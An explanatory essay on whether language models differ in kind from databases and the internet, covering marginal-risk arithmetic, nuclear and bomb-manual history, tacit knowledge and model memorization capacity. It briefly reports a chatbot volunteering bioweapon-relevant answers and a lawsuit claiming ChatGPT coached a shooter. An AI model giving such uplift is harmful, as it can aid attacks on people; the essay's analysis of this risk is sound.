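# Whether AI's capabilities differ in kind from the knowledge stored in databases and on the internet

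## What is being compared

Libraries, databases and the web hold more knowledge than any AI model, and some of that knowledge is dangerous. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to answer questions and solve problems. Because the models learn largely from text that is already available, people continue to disagree about what they add. Some hold that a chatbot only repeats what is on the internet, while others hold that it does things with the information that no archive can do.

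Both positions came up in April 2026, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had played a part in a mass shooting at Florida State University the year before. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", according to The Straits Times's *Florida investigating ChatGPT role in US mass shooting* (2026). Uthmeier thought that a person in ChatGPT's place would face a murder charge. The widow of one victim then sued, and her complaint treats ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* (2026).

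The same argument arises in biosecurity. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot before its developer added further safeguards, complained that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm, according to the summary in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls that sceptics in 2023 said all the necessary information was already on Google, and replies that this was never true, because some key steps and much practical know-how were missing. He worries more that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process and fix problems along the way, as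 technical support does for someone with a broken computer, which he describes as "not merely fixed or static knowledge".

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) collects slogans that play down these systems ("glorified autocomplete", "the average of the internet") and slogans that play them up ("superhuman reasoners", "proto-agents"). He argues that each treats a real feature of the systems as a description of the whole. He also cites research in which users confuse generating an answer with searching for one.

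### Four systems, one request

Take a request with nothing at stake: a dinner for six that uses up some leeks and contains neither nuts nor eggs.

A recipe database holds records with fixed fields, such as main ingredient, allergens and number of servings. Someone turns a request into a query that sets conditions on those fields, and the database returns every record that meets them, or nothing if none does. Databases can also combine tables and do calculations, such as using a table of prices to work out a recipe's cost per serving, but whoever writes the query has to specify the operation.

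A search engine works with documents that aren't organized into database fields. It builds an index in advance of which words occur on which pages, finds the pages that match the request, and ranks them by estimated relevance. It then returns a list of links. Someone looking for a pastry recipe without eggs might open the top result, see that it uses an egg, and go on to the next one. If the answer depends on facts from several pages, the reader has to combine them.

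A language model has no recipe records to return. During training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that hold whatever it has learned, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

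−log P(next token | tokens so far)

over a very large body of text. The result, Lin stresses, is no table of ready-made completions. It approximates the whole distribution of language given what has gone before. Further training on sample answers and on human preferences changes the same parameters, and after that they stay fixed while people use the model.

Given a request for a leek recipe, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. After "Soften the leeks in", the word "butter" might have a probability of 0.6 and "olive" 0.25 (the figures are invented). Several hundred rounds produce a recipe. It may not match any recipe that anyone has written down, and quite possibly nobody has ever cooked it.

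*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (Padovani and Nissim, 2026), a project that explains chatbots to the public with a jigsaw puzzle, includes a card titled "ChatGPT is not a database". The card explains that the model has no internal way to look anything up, and so cannot find an answer again in the texts it came from. OpenAI similarly writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that the model keeps no copies of the sentences it processes in training and does not "copy and paste" from them. This is slightly oversimplified, because models can reproduce snippets of their training text, as Lin points out, especially boilerplate and famous passages, even though most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources.

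An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Each call to the model still only predicts tokens, but the surrounding software treats some of the output as an instruction, carries it out and puts the result into the model's next input. An agent asked for the dinner could query a supermarket's stock, find that the egg-free pastry has sold out, switch to a potato topping, check the new ingredients against the list of allergens and fill the online basket.

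The loop that connects a model to outside tools can matter more than the model itself. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave Codex, an OpenAI model, access to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The facts came from the databases, and the model wrote the queries and read the results.

That example also shows how much the products people use now combine these categories. Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the model's input. In one test that Lin reports, adding retrieved pages raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent. Search engines, meanwhile, have begun to write answers. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, so any change had to come from Google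 and not from what people asked. AI answers were available in 7 countries in the first year and 229 in the second. In the United States, the share of queries that received one rose from 42 to 67 per cent. Across the countries with AI answers in 2025, questions received one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for searches for a particular site.

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Six in ten read AI summaries in their search results, according to Search Engine Journal's report of Pew's figures. A person who types a question into Google may well be reading a language model's prose, so comparing AI with "the internet" as products will mislead. It is safer to compare what a system does on a given occasion.

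### Difference in kind and size of risk

People who argue about chatbots and archives usually conflate the question of whether AI differs in kind from earlier information technologies with the question of whether it adds much risk. Answering one doesn't settle the other, since all four combinations of answers are coherent.

| | Adds little risk | Adds much risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind as earlier technologies** | A library replaces its card catalogue with a searchable one | A press copies texts, as scribes did, but cheaply enough to change religion, politics and war |
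| **Different in kind** | A program finds moves in the game of Go that professionals would not have played | A system works out a harmful procedure that no source states, and carries it out |

Some social scientists class language models with print and libraries as "cultural technologies", or ways for people to access what others have recorded. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the models are harmless, because making an old operation much easier can have very large effects, as it did with the printing press.

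The game of Go presents a difficulty for the other side. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which had seemed extremely unlikely for a professional to play. Lin uses it as an example of a system going beyond the human record. Professionals later adopted the move, but little else in the world changed.

Much of the public dispute confuses the two questions. When OpenAI replies that ChatGPT's answers were available elsewhere, it makes a claim about where the information came from, but listeners can easily take it as a claim about how much difference the chatbot made. Amodei's comparison with technical support describes a kind of help that a search engine does not give, but not how many more attacks would follow. He acknowledges this, writing that the best objection to his view is that a model may be useful in principle while the people who could misuse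 it never do.

### Three tests of a difference in kind

"Different in kind" means little without a stated test. At least three tests are possible: what operation the system performs, whether its output existed before, and whether a person still has to turn the information into a result.

**The operation.** Retrieval, which is most of what databases and search engines do, returns something already stored in answer to a query. Synthesis combines separately stored facts into a conclusion or procedure that no single source states. Generation produces text, code, designs or proofs that no source contained. Planning chooses and orders steps towards a goal, and changes them when a step fails. These operations must be distinguished by the task performed, not by the mechanism that performs it. A language model that recites a famous poem word for word predicts every token, which no database does, but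 the task is still retrieval because the user wanted an existing poem and received it.

**Prior existence.** This test is attractive because it depends only on the output, but taken literally it is too easy to pass. A program that shuffles words at random produces new sentences, and a spreadsheet produces totals that nobody has seen before. The test must therefore also require that the output works, so a proof must be valid, code must run, and a recipe must produce a meal. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they would have to show that the output was absent from the training text, which companies seldom let them search.

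Another test is whether a person must act on the information before it has any effect. A cookbook does nothing until somebody reads it, shops and cooks. A chatbot's recipe also leaves the shopping and cooking to the reader, while an agent can take over the shopping. This test separates agents from archives quite sharply, but not from all older software, since computer worms have spread between machines without an operator since the 1980s. A typical worm follows steps its author fixed beforehand, whereas an agent works out at least some of its own steps, so the comparison again depends on what operation each system performs.

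In physical work, the person who acts on the information also supplies tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Amodei and his critics disagree partly about how far patient, interactive advice can make up for a lack of that skill.

The same system can pass one test and fail another, so someone who says that AI is "just information" may be right by one test and wrong by another. An agent that buys a train ticket from a published timetable acts without a person in between, but it doesn't discover anything. The reverse is true of a chatbot that writes a valid new proof.

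### Marginal risk

For the size of the risk the usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing means. As a formula:

marginal risk = P(harm | AI and existing means) − P(harm | existing means)

The two terms describe worlds that are alike except that people in one have AI. Researchers who run uplift trials estimate them by deciding at random who gets the AI. Comparing people who choose to use chatbots with people who don't would be unreliable, because the two groups may already differ in skill and determination.

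To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain crime, independently of one another. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success using books, the web and search engines, and a chatbot raises that to 2 in 1,000. The probability of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent, without the chatbot and 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18.1 per cent, with it. The marginal risk is the difference, about 8.6 percentage points.

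If the chatbot also encourages another 100 people who would not otherwise have tried, the probability with AI rises to about 33 per cent and the marginal risk to about 23.5 percentage points. Uplift, the measured improvement in a person's performance with AI over a comparison group without it, can capture the rise in each person's chance of success from 1 to 2 in 1,000, but not the increase in the number of people who try.

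Both terms of the formula are probabilities of harm, so knowing that the information was public does not tell us whether they differ. If a chatbot picks the right three pages out of ten thousand and explains them, the first term can exceed the second even though every fact was online. The difference can also be zero, when the real obstacle is materials or manual skill, or negative, when the chatbot's confident errors mislead people.

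Marginal risk is an absolute quantity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) stresses this with the example that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. This matters for Amodei's statement that, by Anthropic's measurements of mid-2025, models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Doubling a 1 in 10 chance of success adds a hundred times as much risk as doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance.

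The formula does not include severity. In engineering, risk ordinarily combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts from international safety standards. Under this formula, a technology that made each attack ten times as deadly without changing the number of attacks would have a marginal risk of zero, unless "harm" meant harm above a stated size. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the term differently, applying "marginal risks" to the cyber threats themselves, both new ones that AI introduces and existing ones that it amplifies, so the term covers differences in kind as well as differences in size.

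The result depends on what counts as existing means. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests standard tools such as internet searches. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, compares them with the internet as the most accessible alternative. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that the industry has no shared baseline, and a developer that counts its competitors' models among the existing means will find a smaller difference for the same product.

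## Dangerous knowledge in print, archives and the early internet

Marginal risk depends on what people could do with existing means. For most of the twentieth century those means were books, journals and technical libraries, with the web added in the 1990s. Governments worried about dangerous knowledge in all of these. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory ran an experiment to find out how much a newcomer could achieve using the public literature.

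### The Nth Country Experiment

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and became the fourth country with nuclear weapons. American analysts began to ask how many more would follow, and called this the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design one from public sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

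The two physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, for work on subjects such as beta decay and liquid helium, and none had designed a weapon. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the rules. The team could read anything unclassified and could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but the staff also had to rely on open information. The physicists and the committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have given something away. The committee also volunteered nothing. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, compared it to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist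 is driving the other way.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation.

Nobody built the device, but in April 1967 the laboratory's test group gave the physicists the results of a hypothetical test. The committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

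The experiment is good evidence that capable people could get most of the way to a design using public sources, but much weaker evidence that they could have produced a bomb. The ground rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. According to an appendix to the laboratory's report, a typical reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the largest barrier to a new nuclear power. The physicists also weren't ordinary readers. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The design probably didn't need three years, though, since the team chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found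 it more interesting.

Dobson and Selden thought coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. Relman was disturbed when a chatbot helped with something similar, answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. A library offers little such help to a reader who doesn't know what to look for.

Before releasing the reports, the Department of Energy's reviewers blacked out the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had consulted. Every item on the list was public, so the reviewers must have thought the selection itself was worth protecting.

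### The *Progressive* case

The government made a similar argument in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the manuscript's technical accuracy. Nine days later the government sued to stop publication.

The magazine said that the article contained only what anyone could find by searching diligently. The government replied that some of it had never been published, and that in any case it could restrict public information if the facts became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It was arguing that synthesizing facts could do harm even where retrieving each one was harmless.

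In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted the government a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind against the press that he knew of. He relied partly on a finding that some of the article's central concepts did not appear in the public literature, as the physicist Hans Bethe had testified. The case is therefore a less pure example of synthesizing public information than people sometimes suppose. But Warren thought the public parts also mattered, because Morland had needed skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He compared Morland's work to that of G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

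Warren did not think the article would let a reader build a hydrogen bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, since the work needs a large industry and many resourceful scientists. He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from approaches that fail. As an example of how physicists can lose time, he cited a French group in the late 1930s that left a simple step out of its equation for a chain reaction. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

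Saving time adds to marginal risk whenever the probability of harm is measured over a fixed period. Suppose a country's weapons programme would take twelve years without the article and nine with it (these figures are invented). The article does not change what the country can eventually build, but it raises the chance that the country has the weapon within ten years from zero to near certainty.

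*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) describes how the case ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in another letter. The government dropped the case, the appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published the article that November.

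So the defendants were right that outsiders could put the material together. But those outsiders were practicing physicists and a determined amateur, and they knew from the lawsuit that there was something to find. Dobson and his colleagues had noted a similar advantage over the wartime scientists, because they already knew that a bomb was possible.

### Bomb-making manuals

Conventional explosives are much easier to make than hydrogen bombs, and the Justice Department studied the effects of instructions for them. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress considered banning such material but, concerned about free speech, ordered the study instead.

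In a cursory search of the Library of Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications devoted largely to making bombs and other weapons. A single website listed more than 110 texts. Manuals for soldiers, farmers and road builders contained equally useful information, and nobody could sensibly have removed them from libraries.

Criminals evidently used some of this material. Between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that suspects had obtained from the internet. A suspect in Kansas admitted that he based his device on a description in *Reader's Digest*. Members of a tax-protest group in Minnesota learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet, but the FBI arrested them before they could use it. Some readers mainly harmed themselves. Two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned in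 a kitchen while following instructions from the internet.

Bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department said it had no data on what share of the rise, "if any", came from the wider availability of instructions. It called much of its evidence circumstantial, since finding a manual in a bomber's house doesn't prove that he needed it. The figures also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how many people read the same manuals and did nothing, or how many of the bombers would have managed without them.

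Nuclear weapons again looked different, because the Department knew of nobody who had built a working device from published information. It knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, and roughly half contained sketches or phrases taken from public sources, including thrillers.

Congress eventually made it a crime to teach or distribute such instructions, but only when someone does so intending them to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use them for one. The manuals stayed legal, and many current AI rules also make exceptions for public information.

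### Tacit knowledge

A whole country may struggle to build a nuclear weapon from blueprints, even though one person can build a crude bomb from a magazine. Materials and money explain much of the difference, and many scholars of science think tacit knowledge explains a good part of the rest.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political reason to care about the idea. If scientific skill belongs to the people who practise it and no official can possess it, the state has no business planning research. Historians and sociologists later used the concept, without necessarily sharing the politics, to study how techniques move from one laboratory to another.

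In the best-known of these studies, done in the 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Those that had only written instructions failed, even when the instructions were specific. The ones that succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, received a visitor from one, or stayed in close contact with its staff. The laser's original builders didn't know exactly which of the things they did mattered, so they couldn't have written down everything that did.

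MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They defined tacit knowledge, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition includes both tricks that could go into a manual but that nobody has bothered to write down, and skills, such as the feel of a tool in the hand, that perhaps could never be written down.

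The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb. In a summary of their work for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the design would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists hadn't foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons in a qualified sense. Anyone who started again would have the documents but would still have to rediscover much of the craft.

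Dennis collects cases that fit this view. The designers at Livermore, which opened in 1952, could read everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. If news reports are right, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, with little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own. American laboratories took roughly ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist as a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 designers at that level.

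The three novices who succeeded at Livermore in the 1960s only had to satisfy reviewers on paper, whereas the professionals who failed there in the 1950s had to make something explode. The novices also had roughly another decade of published physics to read and an expert staff to run their calculations.

The organisms used in biological weapons exist in nature and a programme needs no reactor, but *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) argues that the weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations, however much a state spends. It draws on extensive interviews with former participants in the American and Soviet programmes. An earlier article with the same title (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found the same obstacles in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy makes these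 obstacles worse, because people who must hide their work can't share it freely with colleagues or learn from visitors, as Collins's laser builders did.

### How far the argument reaches

None of these cases isolates tacit knowledge from other things that can slow a programme. Livermore's designers deliberately tried weapons unlike those of Los Alamos, so their failures may have come as much from the new designs as from inexperience. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in its four years. Ouagrham-Gormley writes about organization as well as expertise, and a badly run programme can fail even with skilled people.

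Techniques also tend to require less tacit knowledge as they mature. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory tended to depend on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines that people can use with only some training. Someone relying on a study of PCR from its first years would overestimate how much skill it needs today, and the same could be true of older studies of biological weapons.

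In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, Adalja (2015) describes the view that Ouagrham-Gormley set out to correct, which is that scientific advances have simplified work that once took sophisticated skills, and that dangerous organisms are all around us. He says he had presented this view in lectures countless times, with a caveat about tacit knowledge. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one, but no mass-casualty biological attack came. This supports the sceptics only somewhat, since very few people may have tried.

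Dennis's judgement seems about right. A lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined programme, but it makes early failures more common and the whole effort longer and more expensive.

### Which constraints a machine could ease

In all these cases, much of the relevant information was available to the public, but people mostly lacked skilled labour, practice, materials and time. Software could in principle supply some of these.

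Skilled desk work is the most obvious thing a sufficiently capable machine could contribute. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden read, calculated, decided what to ask and wrote reports, none of which requires manual work. Such a machine could also do what Warren credited to Morland, picking the relevant facts out of a large literature, though the effort of joining facts rises steeply with their number. It could also steer its user away from approaches already known to fail.

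Practical skill is harder for a language model to supply, because the model learns mainly from text, and what Collins's laser builders couldn't put into words would not be in it. A model might still help people gain some unwritten knowledge, because people reveal a lot when they describe failures to each other, and because a patient adviser can suggest what to try next. The Soviet and British teams, after all, reinvented techniques that nobody had given them. But somebody still has to carry out each trial and report accurately what happened, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters. Manual skill would have to come from a person, a robot or a machine like the one that made PCR routine. Researchers have since run laboratory trials to test how much advice from chatbots helps novices.

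Software can't produce nuclear material or build a factory. At most it can help someone plan, design or buy one, and suppliers can still refuse to sell and inspectors can still notice.

AI could speed up the reading and calculating that take people months, but it would do little to shorten the years it takes to build a reactor. Dennis points out that acquiring tacit knowledge is slow, which gives intelligence analysts and governments time to think and act. Even a partial saving there would leave them less time to stop a weapons programme.

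## How much a language model stores, and how well

The physicists at Livermore could consult a technical library. A language model without a search tool can recall only what is stored in its parameters, which by current estimates have room for well under one per cent of the text used in training. As a plain store of facts, a model is smaller and less reliable than a good archive, though easier to question.

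### How facts get in and come out

A language model stores facts as a side effect of learning to predict text, without anyone entering them one by one. If "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon" appears repeatedly in the training text in different wordings, training adjusts the parameters until the model gives "Lisbon" a high probability when completing any of them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the feed-forward layers act as a memory made of keys and values. If x is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, the layer computes

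output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each key kᵢ responds to some pattern in the text. When the pattern is present, the product x · kᵢ is large. The function f turns this product into a weight, and the layer multiplies each value vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results. The paper conjectured that each value represents the tokens that tend to follow its pattern. In the Lisbon example, one key might respond to capital cities and another to Portugal, and their values together would make "Lisbon" more likely (this division is invented). According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many of these key-value pairs, or memory cells, as there are numbers in x. A model that uses 4,096 numbers per position would then have 16,384 cells in every layer.

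A database key either matches or doesn't, whereas many keys in a feed-forward layer match to some degree and their values blend. A badly worded question can therefore still reach the right answer. But a question about someone who never existed also produces a blend of values, and the model has no built-in equivalent of an empty result.

*Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a common hypothesis, with exceptions, that attention layers read information and feed-forward layers store it. Some of the support comes from an editing method called ROME, which changes a single factual association by altering a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. But Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained some models without feed-forward layers, and with enough repetition these stored about as much per parameter as the others.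 Ordinary models probably store many of their facts in feed-forward layers, but other layers can evidently store facts too. The key-value account, in which feed-forward layers work like a lookup table, also covers only one fact at a time, and recalling two in succession is harder.

### Measuring capacity

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model memorized it. A model that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or may have learned to multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish "unintended memorization", which is information about particular training data, from generalization, which is knowledge of the patterns behind the data.

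They measure both by compression. The higher the probability a model gives to a text, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode it, namely −log₂ P(text). To isolate memorization, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general patterns:

memorized bits = log₂ P(text | trained model) − log₂ P(text | reference model)

If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 10 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it. Negative differences count as zero.

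To measure the most a model can store, the researchers trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalize from or compress. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the training set grew, the amount a model stored rose until it levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits went unused.

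These capacity measurements used models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. People often cite the range in the study's abstract, 500,000 to 1.5 billion, but the study used its largest models to test whether an outsider can tell if a text was in the training data.

With real text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. After that, they memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate items has to share information between them, which produces general patterns. When given the start of a passage, models trained on the largest datasets completed it correctly no more often for training text than for new text, so they succeeded because the passages were predictable. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data. The web repeats famous passages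 many times, which is consistent with models' ability to recite them.

### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts instead of random tokens. They generated short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person had one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and the employer determined the place of work. With a choice of two pronouns, this comes to about 47.6 bits per person, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test.

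Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. With further training, the models could answer questions such as when a person was born, so they were not simply reciting the biographies they had been trained on.

Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and obtained a lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models were tiny, with two layers and roughly 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and had to memorize one random label for each four-token input. Only the label counted towards the figure. Training included two techniques that discourage memorization: strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Song and Ye needed the figure to compare models in their own experiments, and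 they describe it as storage achieved, not as an upper limit.

The three figures are compatible. Every token of a random string counts towards what a model has stored, but only a handful of details count in a biography, even though the model also has to learn the words that connect them. Repetition also matters. In each of their longest runs, Morris and colleagues trained the model on about two billion sequences, so even in a set of a million, each sequence appeared about 2,000 times. They too say that their method gives only a lower bound.

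Training time alone can drastically change measured capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to finished models. One adapter reached 2.00 bits per parameter, but others measured zero on the largest training sets because training ended before any sequence took fewer bits to encode than a random one. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) looks for the smallest width at which a model memorizes every item, rather than a single constant. Over the range tested, that width grew with the logarithm of the number of items, so a fixed number of bits per parameter may be too simple a rule.

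### A worked example

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, and at 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold 1.46 trillion bits, or 182 gigabytes. At 4 bytes per token, the training text comes to roughly 62 terabytes, so the model could store about 0.3 per cent of it, or less than a tenth of a bit per token. Losses of this kind led the writer Ted Chiang to call ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web.

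| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Storage in 405 billion parameters | Share of 62 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 182 GB | 0.29% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts repeated 1,000 times | 2 | 101 GB | 0.16% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts repeated 100 times | 1 | 51 GB | 0.08% |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 40 GB | 0.06% |

These are all extrapolations. The Llama model is about 20,000 times as large as the largest model used to measure the figure of 3.6 bits, and nobody has run the experiment near that size. Real training data also contains a lot of text with few facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of two when they put a label at the start of the useful text.

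The percentage also makes the model look a little worse than it is, because it compares the information the model stores with the size of the uncompressed text. Ordinary prose is repetitive, so it can be compressed. If good compression shrank the training text tenfold, say, the model's share would be about 3 per cent, which would still leave out most of the detail.

The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages along with books, films and recordings, is much larger again. It holds on the order of 100 petabytes, around half a million times as much as 182 gigabytes. Much of that is video, images and repeated copies of the same pages, so the ratio for distinct written facts would be far smaller, but no plausible correction would bring the model close to the archive in quantity.

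### Models and databases as stores

A database returns exactly the characters that someone entered, whereas a model computes its answer again each time. Rewording the question or randomly choosing a different token can change the answer. Such changes do little harm in a general explanation, but one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless.

Updating is also much easier in a database, where one command changes a record and later queries return the new value. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model may keep giving the old answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a physician whose AI assistant recommends a drug that was phased out three years earlier. Researchers can edit individual facts in the parameters, and a method called MEMIT edits tens of thousands at once, but repeated edits or large batches of them tend to disturb other facts. Zhang and colleagues recommend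 keeping changeable information in documents outside the model wherever possible.

A database record can include who supplied it and when, but a model's parameters have no such label. Even someone with both the model and a particular passage may be unable to tell whether it was in the training data. The usual test checks whether the model predicts the passage unusually well. Morris and colleagues calculate that, for an average passage, this test does no better than chance on models trained with 100 or more tokens per parameter. A chatbot can link to a web page it has fetched, but a reference it produces from memory is recalled text like the rest of its answer, and the case or article it names may not exist.

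Backups aside, an administrator can delete a fact from a database by removing its record, then run the query again to check. A model has no single record to remove. Developers can train it to stop giving an answer, but it may still reveal the same fact when the question is worded differently, and more aggressive training can damage related knowledge. Some developers therefore filter out unwanted text before training.

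Databases contain errors too, since people often enter wrong data. Connecting a database to a model also creates problems, because the search step can retrieve an irrelevant passage or two sources that disagree.

### The reversal curse

A table of people and their mothers can be searched by either name, but language models often can't recall a fact in both directions. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for the child's, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so the researchers also tested Llama models without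 such training. Those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

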